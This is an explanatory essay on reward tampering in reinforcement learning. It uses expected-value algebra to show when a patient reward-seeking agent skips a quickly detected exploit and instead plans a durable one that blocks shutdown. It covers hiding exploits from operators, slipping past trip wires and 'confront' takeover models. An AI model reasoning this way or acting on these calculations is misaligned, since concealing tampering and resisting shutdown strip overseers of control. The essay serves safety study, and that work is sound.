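# Why a far-sighted reward-seeking agent might reject a temporary exploit and plan for a permanent one

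## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by scoring its actions. The score is called the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that its later actions get more reward. Since at least 2011, researchers have discussed the possibility that a capable agent would try to increase its reward by interfering with whatever computes it. An agent that can foresee the consequences of its actions might pass up an easy way of doing this because the people in charge would notice and shut it down. It might then keep doing its job, or it might look for a way to inflate its reward that nobody can stop.

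Suppose an agent checks invoices for a company and earns a reward of 1 for each day of accurate work. The score is stored in a file that the agent can edit. If it wrote in a 10 today, an engineer would see the edit in the logs tomorrow and switch the agent off, and it would receive no more reward.

The agent has three options. It can edit the file and take the 10, which is a *temporary exploit* because the high score lasts only until someone notices. It can leave the file alone and keep checking invoices, which is *ordinary conduct*. Or it can prepare a *durable plan*, which obtains the high score and also removes anything that could end it. Falsifying the logs along with the file would help, but the engineer could still shut the agent down for some other reason, so a durable plan would also have to prevent that.

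The claim is that a patient agent ranks the temporary exploit last. Ordinary conduct yields more total reward from the eleventh day on, so an agent that gives real weight to next month's reward has little reason to choose an exploit that forfeits it. Whether the durable plan ranks above ordinary conduct depends on its chance of success. A successful plan might yield 10 a day indefinitely, but a failed attempt presumably ends in the same shutdown as the temporary exploit. A plan with almost no chance of success would rank below even the temporary exploit, which at least yields its reward once. The simple form of the claim therefore assumes that the durable plan has more than a negligible chance of success.

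### Reward, return and patience

*Reward* is the number that the agent receives at one step. *Return* is the sum of all the rewards from now on, with later ones usually counted for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe reinforcement learning in these terms, as training an AI to maximise the discounted future reward it expects. The choice of γ makes an enormous difference. For a reward of 1 that lies fifty steps away:

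γ = 0.5: 0.5⁵⁰ × 1 ≈ 0.0000000000000009

γ = 0.99: 0.99⁵⁰ × 1 ≈ 0.61

With the first setting, nothing that happens fifty steps from now can matter in practice. With the second, a reward at that distance has to be only about 1.65 times as large as one today to count for the same. (The length of a step matters as well. At γ = 0.99 a reward loses half its weight in about 69 steps, which is ten weeks if a step is a day and barely a minute if a step is a second.)

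A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. Bengio and colleagues illustrate two kinds with chess programs. One is a neural network that proposes a move at once, with any planning it does implicit in what it learned during training. The other searches through a tree of possible moves before it picks one. The argument requires an agent that does something equivalent to this search, and such an agent needs a *world model*, an internal means of predicting the results of its actions. Without one, it could not compare futures with and without the engineer's visit.

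Training searches for a policy that achieves a high return, but that policy may or may not calculate returns itself. The invoice agent is an idealised agent that does, and how closely real systems resemble it is an open empirical question.

Training usually adds up reward over an *episode*, a bounded stretch of activity such as one game of chess or one attempt at a programming task. If the sum stops at the end of the episode, training gives an action no credit for reward that comes after it ends, however close γ is to 1.

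The last concept is *expected value*. Suppose one option returns 25 for certain, and another returns 100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The second has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30, so an agent that maximises expected value takes it, despite a 70% chance of getting nothing. A durable plan is a similar gamble, and ordinary conduct is like the certain return of 25.

### Hacking the reward and tampering with it

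*Reward hacking* means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a robot that cleans an office. If the robot earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it may make messes to clean up. If it earns reward for how much bleach it uses, on the assumption that more cleaning takes more bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain.

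In both cases the scoring works as designed, but it was designed to measure the wrong thing. *Reward tampering* is the kind of reward hacking that interferes with the scoring itself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes this distinction and calls the exploitation of a badly specified reward *reward gaming*. It also lists what an agent could tamper with when the score comes from a reward model, a learned component that predicts what the user wants: the human feedback that trains the model, the observations it takes as input, the code that runs it, or the memory location that holds the result. Bengio and colleagues compare hacking to a company's lawyers finding a tax loophole, and tampering to a company trying to influence how the law is made.

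The line between ordinary reward hacking and tampering is less clear when an agent interferes with its own sensors. Amodei and colleagues also imagine a robot that earns reward for seeing no messes and simply shuts its eyes. They count this as ordinary reward hacking, but the robot is interfering with the observation that determines its reward, which the 2018 paper would classify as tampering. How that robot is classified matters little. The invoice agent that edits its score file is clearly tampering, and the distinction matters there because the remedies differ. A better definition of accurate work would not stop an agent that can write to the file.

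Whether an exploit involves tampering doesn't determine how long it lasts, though. An engineer may spot an edited score file within a day, while a gaming trick may keep working for years because nobody thinks to check for it.

An older word for tampering is *wireheading*. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, traces the idea to an experiment by Olds and Milner, published in 1954, in which a rat pushed a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. Papers define the word differently. Amodei and colleagues apply it to an agent that physically replaces its own scoring, such as a board-game player that tampers with the sensor counting the points. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) limits it to interference with the reward program or its output, and calls influencing how people train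 or update that program feedback tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it more broadly, as any manipulation of how rewards are computed or observed. "Reward tampering" is the safer term because it covers all of these.

### Where the argument came from

The argument's first premise is that a reinforcement learner would tamper with its reward at all. Hibbard credits this result to a 2011 paper by Ring and Orseau, which showed that reinforcement-learning agents choose to use a "delusion box", a device that sits between the agent and the world and can raise the reward the agent observes. In Hibbard's descriptions of the two set-ups, neither the rat nor the agent has to account for someone taking the lever or the box away.

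That complication is central to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). One of its examples is an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy. The AI serves the sponsor well until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this goal more reliably. It then conceals the idea until the AI is too strong for anyone to resist.

Later in the same chapter Bostrom considers an AI whose final goal is its own discounted future reward. He argues that tying reward to good behaviour works only while the AI is too weak to seize the reward mechanism. He rejects the comforting idea that such an AI would max out its signal and lose interest in the world like a heroin addict, since even an addict has to secure the supply. Because only the signal has final value to this AI, it would put every spare resource into making the signal larger, making it last longer, or lowering the risk of interruption,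 and it could always add another backup system. This is the durable plan, though he doesn't call it that. The argument is weakest at its starting point, because Bostrom says that in so far as a reinforcement-learning agent has a final goal, that goal is to maximise future reward, without arguing that training would produce such a goal.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out two years later and is deliberately more practical, arguing that talk of superintelligence can make the discussion of accidents needlessly speculative. Its main contribution here is the observation that a sensor or a set of transistors has to compute the reward, although textbook theory treats reward as coming from outside the agent. An agent that can act broadly enough can reach that hardware.

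The paper also contains an early, brief description of an agent turning down a temporary exploit. It suggests trip wires as one defence. These are weaknesses that designers plant on purpose and monitor, so that they can stop any agent that exploits them. Amodei and colleagues caution that a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" the trip wire and leave it alone while still doing harm in less obvious ways.

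Bengio and colleagues recently set out the argument in full. A simple agent, they suggest, just associates reward with doing what people ask. An agent that understands how its own training works may notice that every past success involved a high value being written to a particular memory location. If it could write to that location itself, it could get the maximum reward at every step, whether or not it did what people asked. The operators would object, so its best policy would include preventing them from shutting it down, and it would wait until it had a workable plan before acting.

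Bengio and colleagues call reward tampering the uniquely rational course for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. This strong claim relies on *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, whose assumptions Bengio and colleagues describe as mild. The claim concerns the *optimal* policy for long-run expected reward, but training may produce a policy that is far from optimal, or one that is optimal for something else.

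### The premises, and how each can fail

Laid out step by step, the argument has five premises.

1. The agent pursues reward. Its plans aim at the signal, and the task matters to it only as a way of getting the signal.
2. It can foresee shutdown. Its world model is good enough to predict that the obvious exploit ends with someone switching it off.
3. It cares about later reward, in the thin sense that its calculations give such reward enough weight for shutdown to count as a serious loss.
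4. A lasting exploit is feasible, or will become feasible.
5. It picks the option with the highest expected return.

Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 provide most of the reason for the agent to reject the temporary exploit, as long as its ordinary job yields reasonably high reward. Premise 4 explains why the agent would also plan for a permanent exploit. Any one of the five premises can be false while the others hold, and the agent's behavior then depends a good deal on which one is false.

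If premise 2 fails, the agent takes the exploit and the engineer catches it. Amodei and colleagues reported in 2016 that trained agents find and use glitches to win video games, which requires no foresight about what operators will do. Such exploits are a nuisance, but they are visible and people can usually correct them.

A failure of premise 3 leads to the same behaviour for another reason: the agent sees the shutdown coming and gives it no weight. Some designers have tried to bring this about on purpose. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes an agent that maximises reward only within its current episode. The agent cannot affect the outside world until its human operator leaves the room, which ends the episode, and by then it has already received all the reward it is going to get. Schemes in the outside world therefore earn it nothing. (The paper admits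 that the design is nowhere near practical to run.)

Bostrom considers a related scheme in which the AI values secret number keys that its operators hand out one by one and can quickly destroy. The first key gives it 99 per cent of all the utility it could ever get, the second gives it 99 per cent of the remainder, and so on. Because the next key always accounts for nearly all the remaining utility, the AI has little reason to pursue a long plan that puts that key at risk. Bostrom is not very confident in the scheme, partly because the AI might doubt that the operators will keep handing out keys.

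Premise 4 is mainly about the agent's estimate of the world. An agent has reason to try a durable plan if it believes the plan would succeed, and to hold back if it believes the plan would fail, even when that belief is wrong. Bengio and colleagues use the word *affordances* for the range of actions open to an agent. Their extreme example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be brilliant but can't change anything. An agent in that position keeps checking invoices even if the other premises hold, and from the outside it looks just like an agent that has the goals its designers wanted.

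Premise 5 excludes an agent that prefers a certain return to a gamble with a somewhat higher average return. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, mentions that risk aversion and short time horizons make ambitious long-term investments less attractive. Premise 5 also excludes an agent that stops searching once it finds a good enough plan. Bengio and colleagues themselves note that agents in practice may not find the best plan.

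If premise 1 fails, the other four do not apply. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained an agent on a video game and rewarded it only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level anyway. The reward was exactly right, but the agent had learned to pursue neither the coin nor the reward.

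## How the reward signal could become the goal

The rewards in the coin game fitted two goals during training, the coin and the end of the level. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne base their argument for premise 1 on a similar ambiguity about where reward comes from. When people send a very capable agent a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them.

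### The magic box

Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a thought experiment in an article in The Decoder. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. This assumption is generous because it removes the problem of designing a good score. The agent sees the box through a camera, and software reads the digits in the image to produce the agent's reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect that reward.

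Suppose that on three successive days the box shows 0.58, 0.61 and 0.60, and the agent receives exactly those rewards. Its record fits two hypotheses:

- The reward equals the number on the box.
- The reward equals the number the camera sees.

In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Cohen calls the box hypothesis the *distal* model, because the box is far from the agent's own computation, and the camera hypothesis the *proximal* model. More days of ordinary work won't help the agent choose between them, because the box and the camera always agree. It can test them by writing 0.9 on a piece of paper and holding it in front of the lens while the box still shows 0.60. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.60, and the camera hypothesis predicts 0.9.

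The agent receives 0.9 because the software reads whatever number is in front of the camera. The box hypothesis no longer fits the agent's history, so from then on the agent chooses actions that raise that number. It could do this by improving the world, but holding up a paper with a 1 on it is much easier.

A better camera would not help. If the designers ran a cable from the box to the computer, the agent could interfere with the cable and get the same result. The abstract's remark that "no observation can refute" the hypothesis that the reward itself was the point makes sense in this light: whatever the agent learns about its reward, it learns from rewards that have already come through the channel. (The agent might go on to ask whether the reward follows the camera or a wire behind the camera. Either answer serves the argument, because a capable agent could control either one without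 improving the world.)

### What the inference needs

A second version of the abstract of *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* is more cautious, stating that "given a few assumptions" the agent "may hypothesize" that the reward itself was the goal. In the interview, Cohen goes through six assumptions, four of which bear on this step. The agent must form hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes giving something up for information that is worth having. It must not start out strongly convinced that the camera hypothesis is false, and the test must require little sacrifice.

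The last three trade off against each other, which a made-up calculation shows. Say the box usually displays 0.6 and arranging the experiment costs the agent one step's reward. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can afterwards get 1 at every step, a gain of 0.4. Let w be the probability it gives to the camera hypothesis and N the number of later steps it cares about, all equally. Leaving shutdown aside, the test is worth its cost if

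w × 0.4 × N > 0.6

For the test to be worthwhile, the agent needs to care about only four later steps if w = 0.5, but more than 1.5 billion if w is one in a billion, which is about 48 years at one step a second. Discounting has a similar effect. At γ = 0.99, the weights of all later steps add up to 99, so the test is worthwhile if w is above roughly 1.5 per cent. At γ = 0.5, they add up to 1, and the test is never worthwhile, however likely the camera hypothesis is.

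The claim that the experiment would sacrifice only one step's reward also assumes that nobody objects to the experiment. If the operators would switch the agent off for covering the camera, the agent could lose all its future reward. Cohen defends the assumption that testing sacrifices little reward by saying that a brilliant agent can usually come up with such a test. That seems plausible for an agent with many possible actions, since a moment's glare on the lens might work as well as a piece of paper, but he offers it as a judgement and doesn't derive it.

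### Three things an agent could maximise

The agent in front of the magic box maximises the number it receives. Designers could build an agent that maximises something else, and whether that agent has a reason to tamper depends on what it maximises.

A *reward function* is the rule, usually a program, that turns information about the situation into a reward. A *utility function* assigns a value to outcomes, and the agent applies it itself when it compares plans, so it needs no score from outside. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out that AIXI, a standard mathematical ideal of a general learning agent, covers only agents that maximise an external reward signal. They extend it to utility functions over whole histories of actions and observations, and cite the argument of Cohen and his co-authors as one reason for doing so.

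A less drastic change keeps the reward function but has the agent judge every future by the function it has now. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* traces this idea to Schmidhuber and calls it *current-reward-function optimisation*. The paper tests designs in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. The reward at each step is

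(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area)

Each setting is +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the grid. When the agent stands on that tile, the setting flips. The settings start out wrong, so rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects the settings.

With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the reward is 0 under both the initial and the corrected settings, but 2 if both settings are +1. An agent that maximises incoming reward therefore does best by setting both to +1 and collecting everything, and the optimal standard agent does this.

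Now suppose an agent has a fixed utility function over the state of the grid, which assigns positive value to diamonds in the goal area and negative value to rocks there. Flipping a setting doesn't move any diamonds, so this agent has no reason to step on those tiles.

An agent that judges the future by its present reward function has no reason to change that function's settings for extra reward. It can foresee that different settings would bring in more, but it scores that future with today's settings, under which the change earns nothing. It may still have a reason to prevent a user from correcting the settings, depending on how it plans. Suppose the user wants diamonds, but the present settings reward rocks. One version of the agent takes into account that a correction would change its own later choices. It predicts that after a visit to the user it would start collecting diamonds, which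 its present settings count as a loss, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. Another version plans as if its present settings would govern all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, who corrects the settings, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

These results hold only if, among other conditions, the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the reward function, for instance, the agent might change it to persuade them that the agent is inclined to cooperate.

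Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* reports an experiment with learning agents in a variant of the grid, modelled on a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules by pushing words around. There were more rocks than diamonds, so an agent could get the most reward by pushing the word that determined the reward and then collecting rocks. The standard agent quickly learned that tampering increased its reward. The current-function agent didn't tamper, and it was much better at collecting diamonds but received less reward. Choosing between the agents by reward alone would therefore have favored the one that tampered.

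### False inputs and the delusion box

The current-function design needs a reward function that the agent can apply to hypothetical situations. In the magic-box set-up, the obvious candidate is the software that reads the digits. An agent that judged its plans with that software would leave it alone, but it could still hold up the paper, because the software would read 0.9 from it.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a separate problem with its own grid. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it appears to see in the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain tile. The agent gets the maximum reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without changing the reward function.

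The delusion box generalises this trick because it can rewrite anything the agent observes, not only the reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau consider four kinds of agent that might use one. The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to set its observed reward to the maximum of 1. If its average reward without the box is r, it starts using the box no later than when it puts the probability that the box exists above 1/(2 − r), which is about 71 per cent for r = 0.6. The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal but recognises success from its observations, so it uses the box to produce observations that count as success. The prediction-seeking agent gains by correctly predicting its next observation, so it uses the box to make its observations easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it gains by ruling out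 hypotheses about the world and can't learn anything from a signal it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau support most of these results with arguments rather than full proofs.

The reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only its reward and still sees everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world to get what they seek, so they can't see what is happening around them while they use the box. This difference matters for durable plans because an agent that expects someone to interfere would presumably rather be able to notice the attempt.

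The goal-seeking agent also shows that replacing reward with utility isn't enough if the agent computes the utility from what it observes. Wyeth and Hutter's extension of AIXI is general enough to include agents with this weakness. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes an agent that first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the modelled world. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs, which he can't see but is confident are resting in the kitchen. Such an agent can predict that the delusion box would change its observations but not the dogs' state, so it gains nothing by using the box.

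Such an agent can still be deceived, because it has no direct access to the world. If somebody else tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera lens, its model may contain a diamond that doesn't exist. But the agent has no reason to tape the picture there itself. Hibbard supports the proposal with two examples but no general proof. The proposal also requires the designer to describe in advance the things the agent should care about, so that the agent can find them in a model it hasn't learned yet. If the description fits the wrong part of the model, the agent will competently pursue the wrong thing.

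### Could something block the inference?

A strong enough prior for simple hypotheses would keep an agent from treating the reward signal as its goal. Cohen gives the example of a chess program. "I get reward when I win at chess" is far simpler than a hypothesis that involves planet Earth, a computer simulating the game, and a physical signal that someone could alter. A rational agent would spend no time on the more complex hypothesis, and it is hard to see how it could test it through chess moves alone. Cohen expects this protection to fade for agents that do varied work in the world, because they have to understand cameras and computers anyway. Once they do, the hypothesis that reward comes from a physical signal takes little extra effort to represent.

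The interviewers at Hear This Idea suggest covering the camera a few times during training and marking those rewards as false, to teach the agent the difference. Cohen replies that the mark is a signal too. If an operator presses a button to mark a reward as false, the camera hypothesis becomes "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits the data as well as before. This version is more complicated, though, and Cohen leaves open whether enough such interventions could make the hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it.

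A strong prior also has to favour the right hypothesis, and the agent in the coin game seems to have been convinced of the wrong one. Cohen attributes such failures to too little open-mindedness. He thinks agents will be less capable if they become certain of one explanation when their past experience fits several. If he is right, designers who want capable agents will tend to build ones that take the camera hypothesis seriously.

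Another option is to give the agent a richer source of information about the goal. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent receives no reward. It watches what people do, infers what they are trying to achieve, and pursues that. Cohen finds the same ambiguity here. The agent could infer that people are pursuing what is good for them, or that they are trying to get records of human-like actions into its machine, since every action it has seen had that effect. The second reading sounds absurd, and Cohen concedes that an agent might be more likely to dismiss it than the camera hypothesis.

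The remaining way to avoid this outcome is to have an agent that doesn't run the experiment. A short-sighted agent may not run it, because a test uses up too much of the time it cares about. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that violates the assumption about rational planning. It keeps many models of the world that fit its experience reasonably well, and it judges each course of action by the worst outcome that any of them predicts. At least one model nearly always predicts a bad outcome for an unfamiliar action, so the agent avoids such actions. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act in its place. Cohen thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce such an agent unless someone sets out to build it.

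Declining to experiment may not be enough without the pessimism. A visitor could walk past the camera with a number on a T-shirt, and the agent would learn the result of the experiment without running it. The pessimistic agent would still have some protection, because it would avoid the unfamiliar actions needed to exploit what it had learned.

This argument assumes an agent that already treats reward as its guide to what it should do. The interviewers object that training may simply select behaviour that scores well, without producing an agent that tries to get reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games. It can't know in advance what each game requires, so to do well it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with whatever it observes. This reply is stronger for systems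 that must work out new goals as they go than for a system that does one narrow job, which Cohen accepts might do well without such reasoning. Experiments would have to show whether trained networks pursue reward at all.

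## Comparing a temporary exploit with a lasting one

Whether an agent that pursues reward turns down an exploit depends on how much reward each of its options gives and for how long. Simple algebra is enough to compare the options, and the agent still takes the exploit in some cases and simply does its job in others.

### What each option is worth

Rewards here are scaled so that 1 is the highest the agent can get in a step, and a shut-down agent gets 0 at every step from then on. Ordinary conduct gives a reward of w per step, between 0 and 1. The invoice agent got 1 for a day's honest work and 10 for an edited score, so its w is 0.1 on this scale.

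An agent that does its job receives w now. It receives w again at the next step only if nobody has shut it down, which has probability 1 − p, and that later reward counts for γ times as much. Every further step brings in the same two factors again:

w + wγ(1−p) + wγ²(1−p)² + … = w/(1 − γ(1−p))

In this formula, discounting and the risk of shutdown both shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step. For an agent that sticks to its job, γ = 0.99 with no risk of shutdown gives the same value as no discounting with a 1 per cent risk after every step. Below, x stands for the product γ(1−p).

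The temporary exploit pays 1 instead of w and carries the higher shutdown risk q:

1/(1 − γ(1−q))

If the engineer is certain to switch the agent off the next day, q is 1 and the expression equals 1, which is one day of maximum reward.

An agent with a durable plan does its job for n steps, prepares in the meantime, and makes its attempt at step n. The chance of lasting that long and the discount over n steps together come to xⁿ. Success has probability s and brings a reward of 1 at that step and every later one, which is worth 1/(1−γ). Failure means shutdown and brings nothing. The value of the plan is

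w(1−xⁿ)/(1−x) + xⁿ · s/(1−γ)

where the first part is what the agent earns from its job before the attempt.

This formula overstates the plan's value because it assumes that preparing sacrifices no reward and raises no suspicion, and that success removes every later risk. It also uses only the average outcome, so it fits an agent that doesn't mind risk.

### An illustrative example

The made-up values γ = 0.99, w = 0.5, p = 0.001, q = 0.2, n = 50 and s = 0.5 illustrate the comparison. They give x = 0.98901 and x⁵⁰ ≈ 0.575.

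Ordinary conduct: 0.5/0.01099 ≈ 45.5

Temporary exploit: 1/0.208 ≈ 4.8

Durable plan: 19.3 + 0.575 × 50 ≈ 48.1

The exploit pays twice as much per step as the job but lasts five steps on average, while the job lasts a thousand. The durable plan comes out ahead of the job by only about 6 per cent, even though success would double the agent's reward for good, because half of all attempts end in shutdown. (With s fixed, the agent would do slightly better to make its attempt at once, so it would wait only if waiting improved its chances.)

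Changing one number at a time can put any of the three options on top:

| Change to the example | Ordinary conduct | Temporary exploit | Durable plan | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 4.8 | 48.1 | Durable plan |
| γ = 0.8 | 2.49 | 2.78 | 2.49 | Temporary exploit |
| q = 0.01 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 48.1 | Temporary exploit |
| p = 0.01 | 25.1 | 4.8 | 34.2 | Durable plan |
| w = 0.9 | 81.9 | 4.8 | 63.5 | Ordinary conduct |
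| s = 0.4 | 45.5 | 4.8 | 42.3 | Ordinary conduct |

### Which exploits the agent would take

Setting the exploit's value against that of ordinary conduct and solving for γ shows how patient the agent has to be. It prefers the exploit when

γ < (1−w)/((1−p) − w(1−q))

In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.83. Below that threshold, a few steps at full reward outweigh all the reward the agent expects from a long period at half reward. Whether training produces agents above or below such a threshold is an empirical question.

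However, patience makes the agent reject only the exploits that people notice quickly. At γ = 0.99, it still prefers the exploit to its job if q is below about 0.012, meaning people take at least 83 steps on average to notice. At that threshold, the job would last twelve times as long as the exploit, but the exploit gives double the reward while it lasts, and most of the job's extra time is so far ahead that discounting removes nearly all its value.

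The reward w from doing the job also affects which exploits are tempting. The limit on q rises to about 0.10 if w is 0.1, as for the invoice agent, and falls to about 0.002 if w is 0.9. A patient agent whose job gives a high reward would therefore use only the exploits that people are worst at detecting, so an operator who saw no exploits could not conclude that there were none.

This comparison assumes that detection leads to shutdown. If the engineer merely repaired the score file and put the agent back to work, the agent would collect the high reward for a while and then carry on as before. In the example, that is worth about 48.1, more than the 45.5 from doing the job throughout. The durable plan has the same value, but only by coincidence. A far-sighted agent has a reason to hold back only if it would lose something by being discovered.

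### How likely a durable plan must be to succeed

Until step n, an agent with a durable plan earns the same as an agent that just does its job. The date of the attempt therefore drops out of the comparison, and the plan is better whenever

s > w(1−γ)/(1−γ(1−p))

In the example, this break-even probability is 0.455. It falls to 0.25 if p is 0.01, because a job that may end soon is worth less, and it rises to 0.82 if w is 0.9, because an agent that gets more reward from its job has more to lose.

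The denominator equals (1−γ) + γp, so the effect of shutdown risk depends on how large p is relative to 1−γ. If p is much smaller, discounting reduces the value of future reward far more than the risk of shutdown does, and the break-even probability is close to w. If p is much larger, the risk of shutdown dominates and the break-even probability can be very small. At γ = 0.9999, with the other numbers as before, it is about 0.045, so the agent would attempt a plan that fails 19 times out of 20.

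The risk p can exist even if nobody suspects the agent. *Reward button alignment*, a post about an AI that works for people because it wants them to press its reward button, quotes Bostrom on why such an AI might go unrewarded. Its operators might change their minds, raise their standards, fail to recognise good work or become incapacitated. He adds that these risks combined might exceed the risk of trying to seize the reward mechanism.

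The same post describes a bargain in which the owner gives the AI 100,000 dollars and promises to press the button if it turns the money into a billion. The owner withdraws the billion, then waits a year before pressing the button, to check for fraud or other foul play. At γ = 0.99 per day, a reward a year away keeps only 2.6 per cent of its weight, so the promise would hardly influence the agent. At γ = 0.9999 it keeps 96 per cent and the bargain can work, but a 5 per cent chance of success is then enough to justify planning for a lasting exploit. An owner who wants time to check the work therefore needs an agent patient enough to find unlikely plans attractive. According to the post, the arrangement fails once the AI can seize the button, and security around the button is a way to delay that.

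Giving the agent more reward has the opposite effect. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving a reward-seeking AI nearly everything it wants as long as developers don't catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. In theory, an AI with only cheaply satisfied preferences would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded a high fraction, such as 0.99, of its confidence that the developers would keep rewarding it this way.

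The break-even formula gives a similar result, but small changes in the agent's trust can overturn it. Suppose w and γ are both 0.99. If the agent sees a 0.01 per cent chance per step that the payments will stop, the plan needs a 98 per cent chance of success to break even. If it sees a 1 per cent chance per step, the plan needs only about 50 per cent. Small doubts about the developers' word add up because the agent has to rely on it again at every step.

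The proposal also leaves little reward to motivate good work, since the bonus has to fit between w and 1. According to the post, a satisfied AI could plausibly become lazier, though some further training might fix this. More seriously, no amount of reward deters a system that is nearly certain to succeed, or one that wrongly believes it is. The post proposes the idea for early systems and predicts that it will fail for vastly more powerful ones. It might even backfire if the AI also has a more ambitious goal, because once its desire for reward is satisfied, that other goal would guide its behavior.

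### A model of takeover

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, makes a similar comparison for an AI that could seize control from its operators. The AI earns a reward r at each step of normal operation. As long as people are in control, they shut it down with probability p per step, and it then enters a state H in which it never earns anything again. It can also choose an action called Confront. This costs a one-off amount C and takes the AI to a state A, where it goes on earning r and nobody can shut it down. The two policies are worth

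staying under control: r/(1 − γ(1−p))

confronting at once: −C + γr/(1−γ)

The value of staying under control has the same formula as the value of ordinary conduct, with r in place of w. Confronting takes up the first step, so the agent starts receiving the safe stream of reward one step later.

For γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and r = 1, staying is worth 50.25 and confronting is worth 99 − C. The AI confronts if C is less than 48.75, so it would give up almost 49 steps of reward to remove a 1 per cent risk. At γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the threshold falls to about 3.7. Saklakov also shows that when C is zero, the AI confronts only if it is patient enough for γ to exceed (1−√p)/(1−p), which is about 0.91 when p is 0.01.

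In this model, the AI earns reward r per step both before and after taking control, so all it gains is safety from shutdown. A reward-seeker that already receives the maximum reward for its ordinary work can therefore still have a reason to act against its operators.

The result depends heavily on assuming that confronting always works. If it works with probability s and failure means shutdown, the AI needs s × 99 > 50.25, or a chance of success above about 51 per cent, even when confronting itself loses the AI no reward. Saklakov's abstract uses this same setting of γ and p as its example of a strong incentive to eliminate the threat of shutdown, but an AI that thought it was slightly more likely to fail than to succeed would have no such incentive.

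The model also contains no temporary exploit, because no action gives the AI a reward above r in any step. It helps answer whether a far-sighted agent would prefer a durable plan to doing its job, but not whether it would turn down a quick hack. Saklakov's treatment of aligned AI adds little, because he represents alignment by making C so large that confrontation is never worthwhile, which immediately implies the theorem that aligned AIs don't confront.

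Saklakov also argues that if both sides know the AI stands to gain from confronting, people have a reason to shut it down first, and he concludes that no stable peace is possible. His calculation of the gain holds p fixed, although he acknowledges that an AI expecting an imminent shutdown would have more reason to act. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) identifies the fixed probability as a common feature of such models. This simplification matters for the durable plan too, because raising p from 0.001 to 0.1 in the illustrative example lowers the break-even probability from 0.455 to about 0.046. If operators become suspicious and readier to use the off switch, a rash attempt becomes more attractive to an agent that notices the change and still has time to act.

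### Why the zero point matters

These calculations set the value of shutdown to 0 and every reward to 0 or more. These settings can affect which plan the agent prefers, because an agent receives no rewards after shutdown. Subtracting 1 from every reward therefore lowers the value of a plan less if the plan leads to earlier shutdown. If the agent never stopped receiving rewards, the subtraction would lower the value of every plan by the same amount and leave the agent's choice unchanged.

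In the illustrative example, subtracting 1 from every reward changes the job's reward to −0.5 per step and the exploit's to 0. Ordinary conduct is now worth −45.5 and the durable plan −19.3, while the exploit and immediate shutdown are both worth 0. The agent that rejected the exploit for the sake of its future now takes it immediately, or shuts itself down if it can.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this for agents like AIXI. These agents predict the future with probabilities that may add up to less than 1, and the paper interprets the shortfall as the probability of death, meaning that the agent stops observing and acting. An agent that maximises expected reward treats death exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, even if it has no explicit representation of dying. If rewards are never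 negative, for example between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows how its environment works avoids certain death when some alternative has value. If rewards are between −1 and 0, death is the best possible outcome, and such an agent seeks certain death when all rewards are negative.

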